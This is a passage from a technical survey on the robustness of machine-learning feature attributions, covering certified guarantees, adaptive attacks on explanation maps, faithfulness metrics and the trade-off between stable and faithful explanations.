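where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes for the selected features alone. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.8, so the guarantee covers any two added patches. Using the full image's probabilities instead gives the number of unselected features that someone can remove from the full image. This number is usually larger, because the classifier is more confident when it sees more of the image.

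If each of n features were masked independently, computing the model's exact average output could take up to 2ⁿ runs. MuS instead uses one random number to set the whole mask, which leaves only 64 different masks. With λ = 1/8, each patch is visible in exactly eight of them. Running the classifier on all 64 gives the exact average, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

The gap p₁ − p₂ can't exceed 1, so r can't exceed 1/(2λ). The limit is one feature for λ = 1/2, two for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8. Stronger guarantees require more masking, which lowers accuracy. In tests on ImageNet and tweets, accuracy fell especially far for ResNet-50 and less for the two transformers, even though Xue and colleagues had fine-tuned all three on masked inputs. They also searched for additions that would change the prediction. They often found none until they had added up to half of the patches, so the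 guaranteed r is probably much too low.

Neither kind of guarantee covers changes to the pixels themselves. The guarantees also don't reveal whether a model is scaffolded, because they describe only how the model behaves on masked inputs.

### Testing a random sample of additions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often additions change the prediction, instead of whether any of them can. Their stability rate is the share of all ways to add up to r features that leave the prediction the same. The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates this rate by trying N random additions. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

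N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough, regardless of the number of features. Confirming only that changes are rare takes fewer samples. If 459 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, the user can be 99% confident that at most 1% of additions would change it.

SCA works on the original classifier, so it does not reduce accuracy. It also gives useful results for much larger additions than MuS can. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and tested additions of up to 100 patches. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates on images, and every explainer beat a random selection of patches. On tweets, the explainers were harder to tell apart.

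An explanation can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. If an explanation selects 49 of the 196 patches, there are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the others. Suppose adding one of those patches always changes the prediction, as in the goldfish example, and no other patch does. That patch appears in only 2% of the additions, so the stability rate is 98%, even though an attacker who can choose the patch would succeed every time.

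Mild masking can raise the stability rate. The researchers proved a lower limit on this rate and showed that masking multiplies the limit's distance from 1 by λ. If the limit was 0.80, λ = 1/2 would raise it to 0.90, provided masking does not bring the output closer to the decision boundary. In their tests, λ = 1/2 reduced accuracy only slightly and made predictions steadier, most clearly for the two ResNets. Using λ = 1/4, which MuS needs to cover even two patches, reduced accuracy considerably more.

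### Guaranteeing that changed features show up

EnsembleSHAP, Wang and Jia's method for voting classifiers, counters explanation-preserving attacks, which change the prediction but not the explanation. A guarantee that the explanation stays the same would help such an attacker. If someone changes a word so that a positive film review is classified as negative, an analyst needs that word to rank higher in the explanation, and EnsembleSHAP guarantees this under certain conditions.

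In the earlier example of a 100-word review with 20 words per vote, suppose 60% of the votes are positive and 40% are negative. An attacker who changes one word can affect only the 20% of subsets that contain it. To flip the result, the attacker must switch at least 10% of all votes, which is half of the votes from those subsets. If at least 35% of those subsets already voted negative, then at least 85% of them must vote negative after the attack.

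Any other word shares only 19% of its subsets with the changed word, so its negative share can rise by at most 19 percentage points. If the fifth-highest share was 45%, it can reach at most 64%. At most four other words can then outrank the changed word, so it must be among the top five.

The general rule covers an attacker who changes T of d words when each vote uses k words. At least r of the changed words appear among the top e if

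[dΔ/(2k) − (r − 1) + S] / (T − r + 1) ≥ s + 1 − C(d − 1 − T, k − 1) / C(d − 1, k − 1)

Here Δ is the gap between the vote shares of the original class and the new one. S is the sum of the T − r + 1 lowest word shares for the new class, and s is the (e − r + 1)-th highest. All three come from the votes before the attack. The certificate also holds if the votes pass an alternative test that treats the unchanged words jointly. In practice, confidence limits replace the exact shares.

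The guarantee is stronger when the original vote is lopsided and when each vote uses a small part of the input. Wang and Jia also applied the method to images, treating patches as features. Each vote used 5% of the image, and the explanation listed the top 5% of patches. The table gives the average share of changed patches that the certificate guarantees will appear in the explanation.

| Images | Accuracy without an attack | 1 patch changed | 3 patches changed | 5 patches changed |
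|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| Imagenette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These averages may overstate the protection in practice. An image also passes the test if its vote is too lopsided for the attacker to flip, so the averages probably include many images on which no such attack is possible.

For text, the researchers used film reviews from IMDb, shorter review sentences from SST-2 and news articles from AG News. The voting classifiers reached accuracies of 86%, 79% and 91%. In successful attacks that replaced words with synonyms, the ten words EnsembleSHAP scored highest included 29% of the changed words on IMDb, 84% on SST-2 and 53% on AG News. With Shapley values for the underlying classifier, the shares were 24%, 86% and 52%, so EnsembleSHAP had little advantage. The attacks on IMDb replaced about 14 words on average,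 more than a list of ten can include.

### How much the bounds guarantee for a real image

For a 224 × 224 color image divided into 196 patches, the general bound for Shapley values is 28 · L · ‖x − x′‖. If L is 1, the bound guarantees that the attribution changes by less than 0.1 only when the input change is shorter than 0.0036. Raising a single color value by one of its 256 levels is a larger change than that. The pixel certificates by Anani and colleagues have a radius of about 0.10, but they cover only whether a pixel counts as important.

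Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative, because they use the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. They suggest deriving tighter bounds for specific perturbation sizes. The existing bounds are more useful for small tables. For example, a logistic regression with four standardized features and a weight vector of length 2 has L = 0.5. Changing an applicant's record by 0.05 can then move the Shapley values by at most 0.1.

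On the same image, MuS with λ = 1/4 covers at most two added patches, about 1% of the total, even if the classifier is completely confident. SCA can assess additions of 100 patches but does not rule out a harmful addition. EnsembleSHAP's certificate is the most informative of the four against an attacker who alters a few patches, because it holds for any change to their content. But it requires a voting classifier and guarantees nothing if the attacker changes the explanation without flipping the prediction.

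## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

A defense can withstand every published attack and still fail against an attacker who has studied it. For example, an attack on the plain gradient map searches for images that change that map. If a hospital displays a SmoothGrad map instead, the attack may fail only because it targeted a different map. A useful test therefore needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and tunes the attack to it.

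Researchers learned this earlier with defenses for predictions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the network's gradients useless to an attacker, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all 13 that it analyzed. Defenders had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques but fitted them to each defense, and concluded that nobody could automate this work.

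### How a weak attack flatters a defense

Hahnemann and colleagues tested three versions of a dual attack, which changes both the prediction and the explanation, on the same undefended networks. The most obvious version successfully manipulated 22.6% of the explanations, and the other two manipulated 97.6% and 99.3%. The researchers tuned each version in 1,000 trials, so poor settings probably don't explain the gap.

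The obvious version of the attack failed because one of its two goals outweighed the other. The first goal was to raise the classification loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This loss has no upper limit. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to it, whereas the mean squared error between two maps with scores from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The search therefore kept making wrong predictions more confident instead of optimizing the explanation. Tramèr and colleagues warn against such inconsistent loss functions, which can improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

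Under the obvious, weaker version of the attack, networks with no defense looked about as robust as networks trained with ATEX did under the stronger version. A defender who tested with the weaker version could therefore have credited a useless defense with protecting 77% of the explanations.

Attacks can also stop too early. Hahnemann and colleagues ran a dual attack for 5 to 500 optimization steps. Its effect on predictions leveled off quickly, but the explanations kept moving closer to the target for at least 200 steps. They therefore used 500 steps in their final tests, while some other tests stopped after ten or fewer. The 200-step figure comes from one attack on Grad-CAM, so testers need to check convergence again for other explainers and for each defended network.

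Attack settings that work well against an undefended network may not work well against a defended one. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore retuned the attack for each defended network, trying 100 combinations of the step size and the weight given to the explanation. With 435 trained networks, these searches took up most of the study's computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead used the same attack setup for every network, which they considered fairer, although the same settings can be strong against one network and weak against another.

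Even the 2026 study adapted only two settings, whereas Tramèr and colleagues redesigned their attacks around each defense's weak points. This limitation is probably less of a problem for ordinary adversarial training, which adds no filter or other component for an attacker to work around. Athalye and colleagues also found no sign that adversarial training hides useful gradients from attacks on predictions.

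Results also depend on the attacker's goal. Hahnemann and colleagues trained one version of X-TRADES against prediction-preserving attacks that tried to make the explanation maps show a square. A dual attack with the same target succeeded on only 0.1% of the explanations. But a dual attack that tried to change the maps as much as possible moved them almost four times as far as it moved the maps of a version trained against that attack (a mean squared error of 0.068 compared with 0.018). Untargeted tests are more informative for a defender because if no attack can move a map far from the original, none can make it match a very different target.

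### When zero second derivatives look like robustness

An attack needs the second derivatives of the class scores to find the small image change that would alter a gradient map most. In a ReLU network, these derivatives are zero except where a unit switches on or off, so the attack has no gradient to follow and may barely change the image.

In the max example, all second derivatives are zero at (1.01, 1.00), yet a step of length 0.014 moves the whole attribution to the other feature. The failed search would make the explanation look perfectly stable at one of its most fragile points.

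Testers commonly attack a smooth approximation of the network, as Wang and colleagues describe. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) notes that images found this way also change the explanations of the original ReLU network, so that network only appeared robust because of how it was tested. Tang and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus while training the networks for their ATEX tests, so their results do not show how well ATEX would protect a ReLU network.

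Mehrpanah and colleagues kept ReLU but explained the logarithm of the class probability instead of the class score. The softmax function gives this logarithm nonzero second derivatives, but they contain no information about nearby kinks. With only two classes, the gradient of the log-probability changes length between kinks but never direction, so the researchers' measure, which compares only directions, doesn't detect the change. Their approach is more informative with the ten classes used in their experiments, but it could still miss a sudden change at a kink.

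Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because it lacks useful gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that the attack missed.
- A much larger limit on the perturbation does not increase the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even without a limit.

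The last two signs can mislead when the attack targets an explanation. A linear model, for example, has the same gradient map for every input, so even an unlimited attack on the input cannot change it. The absence of all five signs also doesn't prove that an attack is strong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the signs do not cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

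Testing random perturbations is a useful comparison but a poor substitute for an attack. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, estimates max-sensitivity from ten random perturbations per image and acknowledges that this is not a worst-case bound. If one perturbation in a hundred changed the attribution map drastically, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 90% of the time.

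### When the metric exaggerates the damage

A test can also make explanations look more fragile than they are. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) found that random perturbations could appear as damaging as established attacks. They attributed much of this to metrics such as top-k overlap, which count a shift to an adjacent pixel as a complete miss. If the most important pixels form a thin vertical line and the whole line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls from 1 to 0, even though a physician would hardly notice the difference.

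Kamath and colleagues proposed LENS, a set of metrics that tolerate small shifts in position. One counts a top pixel in the original map as preserved if any top pixel in the manipulated map lies within w pixels of it, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary top-100 overlap under attack was near 40%, but a tolerance of one pixel raised the score above 90%.

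This increase partly reflects how easy the new test is. The images have only 784 pixels, so if an attack scattered the top 100 at random, about 70% of the original top pixels would still have a new top pixel at most one pixel away. A score above 90% is therefore better than chance, but by less than it seems.

Measuring in both directions helps show how much an attack changed the map. In one flower photograph, the ordinary overlap was 14%. Of the original top pixels, 62% had a new one within two pixels, but only 40% of the new top pixels had an original one that close. The other 60% were more than two pixels from any original top pixel, so the attack had done more than shift the map slightly.

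To compute rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average each pixel's score with its neighbors' scores before ranking the pixels. Averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so existing bounds on how far a gradient map can move still hold. They also propose choosing top pixels that are spread across the image, because the highest scores often cluster in one place even when several parts of the image matter.

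None of these adjustments suits a loan application, because moving the top score between gender and credit history changes the meaning of the explanation, even if the two are adjacent columns in a table.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes current tests based on adversarial attacks because their results also depend on how robust the model's predictions are. It proposes comparing inputs that the model treats as similar. This may separate the explainer's stability from the model's, but it does not show what an attacker could do. The paper also points out that GreedyAS, an explainer that optimizes a particular robustness score, should do best on that score, so using that score to compare explainers is circular. Defenders should likewise include a metric that their method did not optimize.

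### Deciding when an explanation counts as false

To set the threshold for their fooling rates, Hahnemann and colleagues asked seven people whether sample maps were close to the target and took the majority answer for each map. They then chose the threshold that best reproduced these answers, giving equal weight to accuracy on fooled and on unfooled maps.

| Target map | Agreement among the seven people (Fleiss's kappa; 1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | Threshold (mean squared error) |
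|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.73 | 0.084 |
| Right half of the image | 0.70 | 0.141 |
| Left half of the image | 0.45 | 0.132 |

A map 0.10 away from its target would count as fooled if the target were either half of the image, but not if it were the square, so a threshold chosen for one target can be wrong for another. The two halves are mirror images, yet the judges agreed much less about the left one, which suggests that seven judges are too few to set a precise threshold.

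Fooling rates also don't show differences between maps on the same side of the threshold. Under a prediction-preserving attack, PGD-AT and X-TRADES had nearly identical fooling rates. But the average distance to the target was 0.193 for PGD-AT and 0.149 for X-TRADES, so the attack came closer to succeeding against X-TRADES. Reporting the average distance along with the fooling rate shows such differences.

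The choice of distance measure can also change the result. Hahnemann and colleagues show two maps with mean squared errors of 0.03 and 0.04 from the square. The first is also closer by Pearson correlation (0.90 versus 0.83), but the second is closer by structural similarity (0.81 versus 0.69).

A test that compares only the defended network's maps before and after an attack does not measure any change the defense itself causes. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore made three comparisons, shown here as mean squared errors for a prediction-preserving attack that aimed for the square.

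| Comparison | ATEX | CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Defended network: clean image and attacked image | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Clean image: original network and defended network | 0.050 | 0.108 |
| Original network on the clean image and defended network on the attacked image | 0.081 | 0.115 |

Before any attack, CRC changed the maps of clean images about twice as much as ATEX did. Its attacked maps also ended up farther from the original explanations than ATEX's, although CRC looks slightly more stable in the first row.

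### A protocol for defenders

Several of these steps adapt the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses for predictions.

1. **State the threat model.** Specify what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For input manipulation, give the size limit. For model manipulation, say how much accuracy the attacker may sacrifice. If the defense uses random noise, assume that the attacker knows its distribution but not the particular draws.
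2. **Attack the whole defense.** The attack should target the explanation that the user will see, after any smoothing, projection or averaging. If the defense includes a detector, the attack also has to avoid an alarm.
3. **Tune the attack to each defended model.** Try several settings and search methods, and consider how the defense might fail.
4. **Check convergence.** Add optimization steps until the effect on the explanation levels off. Compare the result with random noise and larger perturbations.
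5. **Vary the test.** Use targeted and untargeted attacks, and train several networks with different random starting weights. Under one attack in the 2026 study, CRC's average fooling rate was 38%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.
6. **Use several metrics.** Compare the explanations with those of the original model as well as with one another.
7. **Report the costs.** Give the accuracy with and without an attack, the faithfulness of the explanations, the training time and the time needed for each explanation. Publish the code and all attack settings.

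For faithfulness, Sarpong and Commey describe a standard measure called infidelity. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the drop in the output that the attribution predicts with the actual drop:

average of (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

At (1.01, 1.00) in the max example, the gradient map (1, 0) predicts that lowering the first feature by 0.5 will lower the output by 0.5. The output actually falls by 0.01, which gives a squared error of 0.24.

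Even a certified defense needs such tests, for perturbations beyond the certified radius and for other kinds of manipulation.

### Which defenses have had such a test

The 2026 comparison by Hahnemann and colleagues comes closest to this protocol. They re-tuned the attacks and checked convergence, and they reported accuracy, changes to clean explanations, and training time. But they used one search method, one perturbation limit, and one small dataset, and their results may not hold for larger datasets. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made attributions more robust on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

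A defense can prove much less robust when the attacker knows how it works, as SHAP with TreeEnsemble's samples did. Results for defenses tested only against random noise or older attacks could be similarly optimistic.

| Defense | How researchers tested it | Did the attack target the defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and explanation-aware adversarial training, RAR, ATEX, CRC | Attacks re-tuned for each network, with 500 steps | Yes |
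| β-smoothing and SmoothGrad | Direct attacks on the smoothed maps, though most attacks on β-smoothed maps were shorter than those on unsmoothed ones | Yes |
| MeTFA | An attacker with all of the defender's settings, who also tried to falsify the plain map | Yes |
| Hessian penalty, SSR, R2ET | Optimized attacks on the trained networks | Yes |
| Large learning rate | Optimized attacks with identical settings for every network | Yes, but without re-tuning |
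| Tangent-space projection | Networks altered to falsify the projected maps | Yes |
| Channel-wise feature normalization | Two backdoors designed to survive it | Yes |
| CTGAN and TreeEnsemble sampling | Detectors trained on samples from the defender's generator | Yes |
| On-manifold Shapley values | A model retrained to hide its use of sex, but no scaffolded models | No |
| CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend | Standard scaffolded models | No |
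| Average of three heat maps | Attacks on the combined map | Yes |
| Optimized weights for combining explainers | Random noise | No |
| SHLIME | Detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone | No |
| Smoothing block in an adversarially trained network | Random noise | No |

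## When a stable explanation is a less faithful one

A defense can keep a heat map stable by leaving out part of what the model does. The extreme case is a defense that produces the same heat map for every input, but milder defenses can also leave out some of the model's behavior. This risk is greater when a defense changes the explainer than when it changes the model, and how large it appears depends on how testers measure faithfulness.

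### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody can observe directly which features a network's decision rests on. Testers therefore change the input and compare the model's response with what the attribution implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures. One is infidelity, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual drops in the output. The other two use only the set R of highest-scored features. If s(x) is the model's score for the predicted class, then

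comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the features in R, and a low sufficiency score means those features are enough for the prediction. The deletion test is a gradual version of comprehensiveness that removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scored.

These measures can contradict one another. Suppose a model starts each film review at a score of 0.5, adds 0.3 if the review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9. The table compares two explanations that each name one word.

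| Explanation | Score with only that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "funny" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency favors "excellent" because it contributes most on its own, while comprehensiveness favors "funny" because "superb" makes up for removing "excellent". Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

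Infidelity also depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes one word at a time, the perfect attribution gives "funny" a score of 0.1 and the other two words 0. If the tester always removes all three words, any scores that add up to 0.4 are perfect.

Removing features also creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A network may lose confidence because a grayed-out patch is unfamiliar, even if the patch held no important evidence, and a scaffolded model may apply a different rule to such inputs. The ROAR procedure retrains the model on inputs with the features removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the test then measures a different model from the one that was explained.

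### Changing the explainer or changing the model

A model with one feature shows how smoothing can both help and harm:

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(300x)

The output rises steadily with x, apart from a fine ripple. The slope is 4 at x = 0 and about −2 at x = 0.01, so the plain gradient is very unstable. SmoothGrad with a noise level of σ = 0.01 averages out the ripple and gives 1.03 and 0.97 at the same two points. The table shows how well each explanation at x = 0 predicts the model's response.

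| Increase in x | Actual increase in the output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.52 |

The gradient is more faithful for tiny changes to the input and SmoothGrad for large ones. SmoothGrad would therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether a tiny change could alter the output, and the gradient would mislead someone who wants to know the feature's general effect.

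Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already has robust explanations. They also proved that combining a non-robust model with a kernel, a weighting function that averages over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust. But the explanations may then become less faithful. They proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and supported their theory with experiments on six explainers and four network architectures.

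How much faithfulness a stable explanation loses depends on how faithfulness is measured. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) shows that its measure, with Gaussian perturbations and Euclidean distance, is equivalent to how closely an explanation matches the gradient. The plain gradient then has no error by definition, so smoothing can't improve on it. In the ripple example, such a measure would count only the first row of the table.

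Infidelity can take larger input changes into account, and smoothing looks better by this measure. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found that smoothing at first lowered infidelity, and only stronger smoothing raised it. This fits the ripple example, since a little noise removes detail that is irrelevant to larger changes, but too much also removes trends that matter.

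Under the gradient-matching measure, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and perfectly stable only if the model's gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model. Tadesse and colleagues therefore choose scores that minimize a weighted sum of the faithfulness error and the differences between explanations of similar inputs, and they let the user set the balance. With equal weights, the two inputs of the max example would receive scores of (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). SmoothGrad's noise level is a less predictable control, because in their experiments changing it sometimes had unintuitive effects on faithfulness and stability.

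*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) attributes the grainy look of a ReLU network's gradient map to the network's reliance on high-frequency information. On this view, the grain accurately describes the network, and SmoothGrad hides it. Changing the network's activation function instead reduces the grain itself.

If a developer retrained the example model until the ripple disappeared, the model would become f(x) = x. Its gradient would be 1 everywhere and predict the effect of every change exactly, so the explanation would be both stable and faithful. Real networks can show some of the same benefit. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* found that an adversarially trained network's explanations had both lower sensitivity and lower infidelity.

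In this case, stability does not make the explanation less faithful, but adversarial training usually makes the model less accurate. Stable predictions alone do not guarantee a stable gradient map, as the max example shows, so "robust" has to cover the gradients too.

Retraining a model also doesn't help explain decisions it has already made. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) question whether a retrained model is still the same model. A bank that used its old model to reject someone needs to explain that model, even if it was erratic.

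### Why stable explanations cannot always offer recourse

People rejected by an automated system often want to know what they could change to get a better result. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no attribution method can always provide this information, called recourse, and also be continuous, meaning that its output never jumps as the input changes gradually. Lipschitz stability implies continuity, so no Lipschitz-stable method can always provide recourse for these models either.

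Their definition of recourse sensitivity is lenient. Suppose a person can move an input x by a distance of at most δ. An attribution φ(x) is recourse sensitive if it points from x toward any input within that distance that achieves the desired result. The size of the scores doesn't matter. If no input within reach achieves the result, the attribution can be anything.

One of their examples is an automatic check that rejects an identity photo if the person does not stand out enough from the background. In a simplified version, x is the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the check accepts the photo if |x| is at least 1. Suppose the user can change x by at most 1.05.

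- For x above 0.05 and below 1, the user can reach 1 but not −1. The score must be positive, which tells the user to make the person lighter relative to the background.
- For x below −0.05 and above −1, the user can reach −1 but not 1, so the score must be negative.
- From −0.05 to 0.05, the user can reach either. The score can have either sign, but it can't be zero, because zero points nowhere and the photo would still fail.

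A continuous score that is negative just below −0.05 and positive just above 0.05 must equal zero somewhere in between, but a recourse-sensitive score cannot be zero there. So no attribution for this check can be both continuous and recourse sensitive.

The two requirements conflict when δ, the distance the user can move, is at least 1 but less than 2. If δ were less than 1, no user could fix a photo with x = 0, so the score could pass through zero there. If δ were 2 or more, every user could succeed by making the person lighter, so a constant positive score would work. Fokkema and colleagues expect such conflicts in most nontrivial models, including linear models with one added quadratic feature.

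Popular explainers also fail in practice. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives exactly 2x. This is continuous, but it is zero at x = 0, where the user could raise the output by moving in either direction. The researchers also tested explainers on a rejected photo in which the person and background were equally bright. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME, with the person and the background as its two regions, gave every pixel a large positive score, even though brightening the whole photo would not increase the contrast.

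An explainer that points to the nearest acceptable photo always provides recourse, but its advice reverses at x = 0. The looser definition of robustness, with a fixed tolerance ε, would permit this reversal if the scores were small enough, even though the user would still see opposite advice for two nearly identical photos.

Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways out:

- **Accept rare jumps.** In the photo example, the nearest acceptable photo is ambiguous only at x = 0. But everyone close to that point has a near neighbor who receives the opposite advice.
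- **Restrict the model.** A continuous attribution can provide recourse if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but most useful models are more complicated.
- **Explain more abstract features.** "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected photo and never changes.
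- **List all the options.** Near x = 0, the explanation would say that the person could be either lighter or darker than the background. Users with almost identical photos would then always have at least one option in common.

When an explanation is meant to provide recourse, the researchers would prioritize recourse over robustness. The last two approaches avoid that choice by dropping the usual format of one score per original feature.

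### When a fixed explanation helps the attacker

Stability can also conceal an explanation-preserving attack, which changes the prediction but not the heat map. As Noppel and Wressnegger point out, a defense that keeps explanations fixed under small changes helps the attacker keep the heat map unchanged.

The obvious remedy, requiring a large change in the explanation whenever the prediction changes, would help an untargeted dual attacker, who wants to change both. Attackers can therefore exploit this rule too.

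| What the defense requires | Attack it counters | Attack it permits or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Similar explanations for nearby inputs with the same prediction | Prediction-preserving | Dual |
| Similar explanations for all nearby inputs | Prediction-preserving and dual | Explanation-preserving |
| Very different explanations when the prediction changes | Explanation-preserving | Untargeted dual |

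Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far these requirements conflict. They conflict only when the attacker can change the prediction. If a network's prediction provably stays the same within some radius, explanation-preserving and dual attacks within that radius are impossible, and the defender can safely keep the explanation fixed there. Ordinary adversarial training falls well short of this guarantee, as the successful dual attacks in the 2026 comparison showed. EnsembleSHAP's guarantee about altered words is another way to counter explanation-preserving attacks, and it gives an analyst more information than a large but arbitrary change in the explanation would.

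### The case that stability supports faithfulness

Some researchers treat stability as part of faithfulness. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists giving similar explanations for similar inputs as one criterion for a faithful method.

When a model responds to two inputs in the same way, explanations that differ between them can't both be faithful. Suppose two loan applicants are almost identical, and removing their credit history lowers the model's output by the same amount for both. If one explanation assigns the history 0.2 and the other assigns it 0.6, at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* generalizes this argument. It defines robust infidelity as the worst infidelity at any input near x, and shows that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the difference between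 the two sensitivities sets a lower limit on robust infidelity.

The argument does not apply if the model's output changes as sharply as the explanation does. If a lender's model rejects everyone with an income below $30,000, applicants who earn $29,990 and $30,010 receive different decisions. Faithful explanations of those decisions should differ too, because a stable explanation would hide the threshold.

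*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test called robustness equivalence, designed for models that write an explanation in words along with each prediction. The tester adds increasing amounts of noise to the input and checks whether the explanation and the prediction become unstable at the same noise levels. An explanation fails if it stays the same after the prediction has changed, or if it changes much earlier. Passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since an unfaithful explanation could become unstable at the same noise level as the prediction.

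Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations should be reproducible, identifying the same mechanism across runs and under perturbations, because otherwise a finding may be noise. They suggest that robust and reproducible interpretation may ultimately lead to faithfulness.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men, the neuron could be detecting either doctors, which would suggest bias, or men. Both interpretations fit the training data. Lee and colleagues want an interpretation that also holds on unfamiliar inputs, such as sentences that state the doctor's gender.

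Lee and colleagues require an interpretation to make correct predictions about new cases, which is more demanding than requiring a steady heat map, because a map can remain steady under noise and predict nothing. They also require interpretations to be falsifiable, and a constant explanation would soon be proved wrong. Their paper therefore supports testing explanations on varied inputs more than it supports smoothing them. However, it is a position paper and reports no experiment in which making attributions more stable made them more faithful.

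The experimental evidence is mixed. Gan and colleagues found that MeTFA slightly lowered some ordinary faithfulness scores but clearly raised scores on versions of the tests that account for noise. They suspect that explanations made without MeTFA overfit to fragile details, much as some networks are more accurate on clean images but fail on noisy ones. However, the noisy tests favor stable explanations, which MeTFA was built to produce.

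*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied a different kind of robustness: how well models cope when shortcuts (misleading cues that happen to predict the label) stop working. One training method made models more robust in this sense but lowered the fidelity of their explanations. The researchers conclude that fidelity must be measured separately, not inferred from robustness. This is only indirect evidence about stable attributions, but it is a reason not to use robustness as a stand-in for fidelity.

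### Choosing a measure to suit the purpose

Whether a defense reduces faithfulness can depend on the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can judge it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

Shanklin and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the concept of faithfulness is incomplete, and don't attribute all of it to measurement error. To say that an explanation accurately reflects a model's behavior, a tester has to decide which inputs to compare, what response would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. In the ripple example, whether smoothing is an improvement depends on whether the tester uses changes of 0.001 or 0.5.

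The intended use can narrow these choices. US lenders who deny an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing those reasons. It ranks possible lists of reasons by the average contribution of the features on each list, measured by a version of the Shapley value that uses a fixed baseline. They found that the form of the notice, the rules on its content and the purpose of disclosure justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give an applicant different reasons, and each could argue that its list is faithful.

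User studies cited by Tadesse and colleagues also found that the best balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. Faithful explanations worked better for people auditing a model for compliance, while robust ones worked better for people answering "what if" questions. An auditor looking for a narrow rule that affects a few applicants should therefore be wary of smoothing, whereas a customer planning for next year may find the general trend more useful. When both faithfulness and robustness matter, the auditor can compute the explanation at several noise levels and note the level at which a feature's score begins to change.
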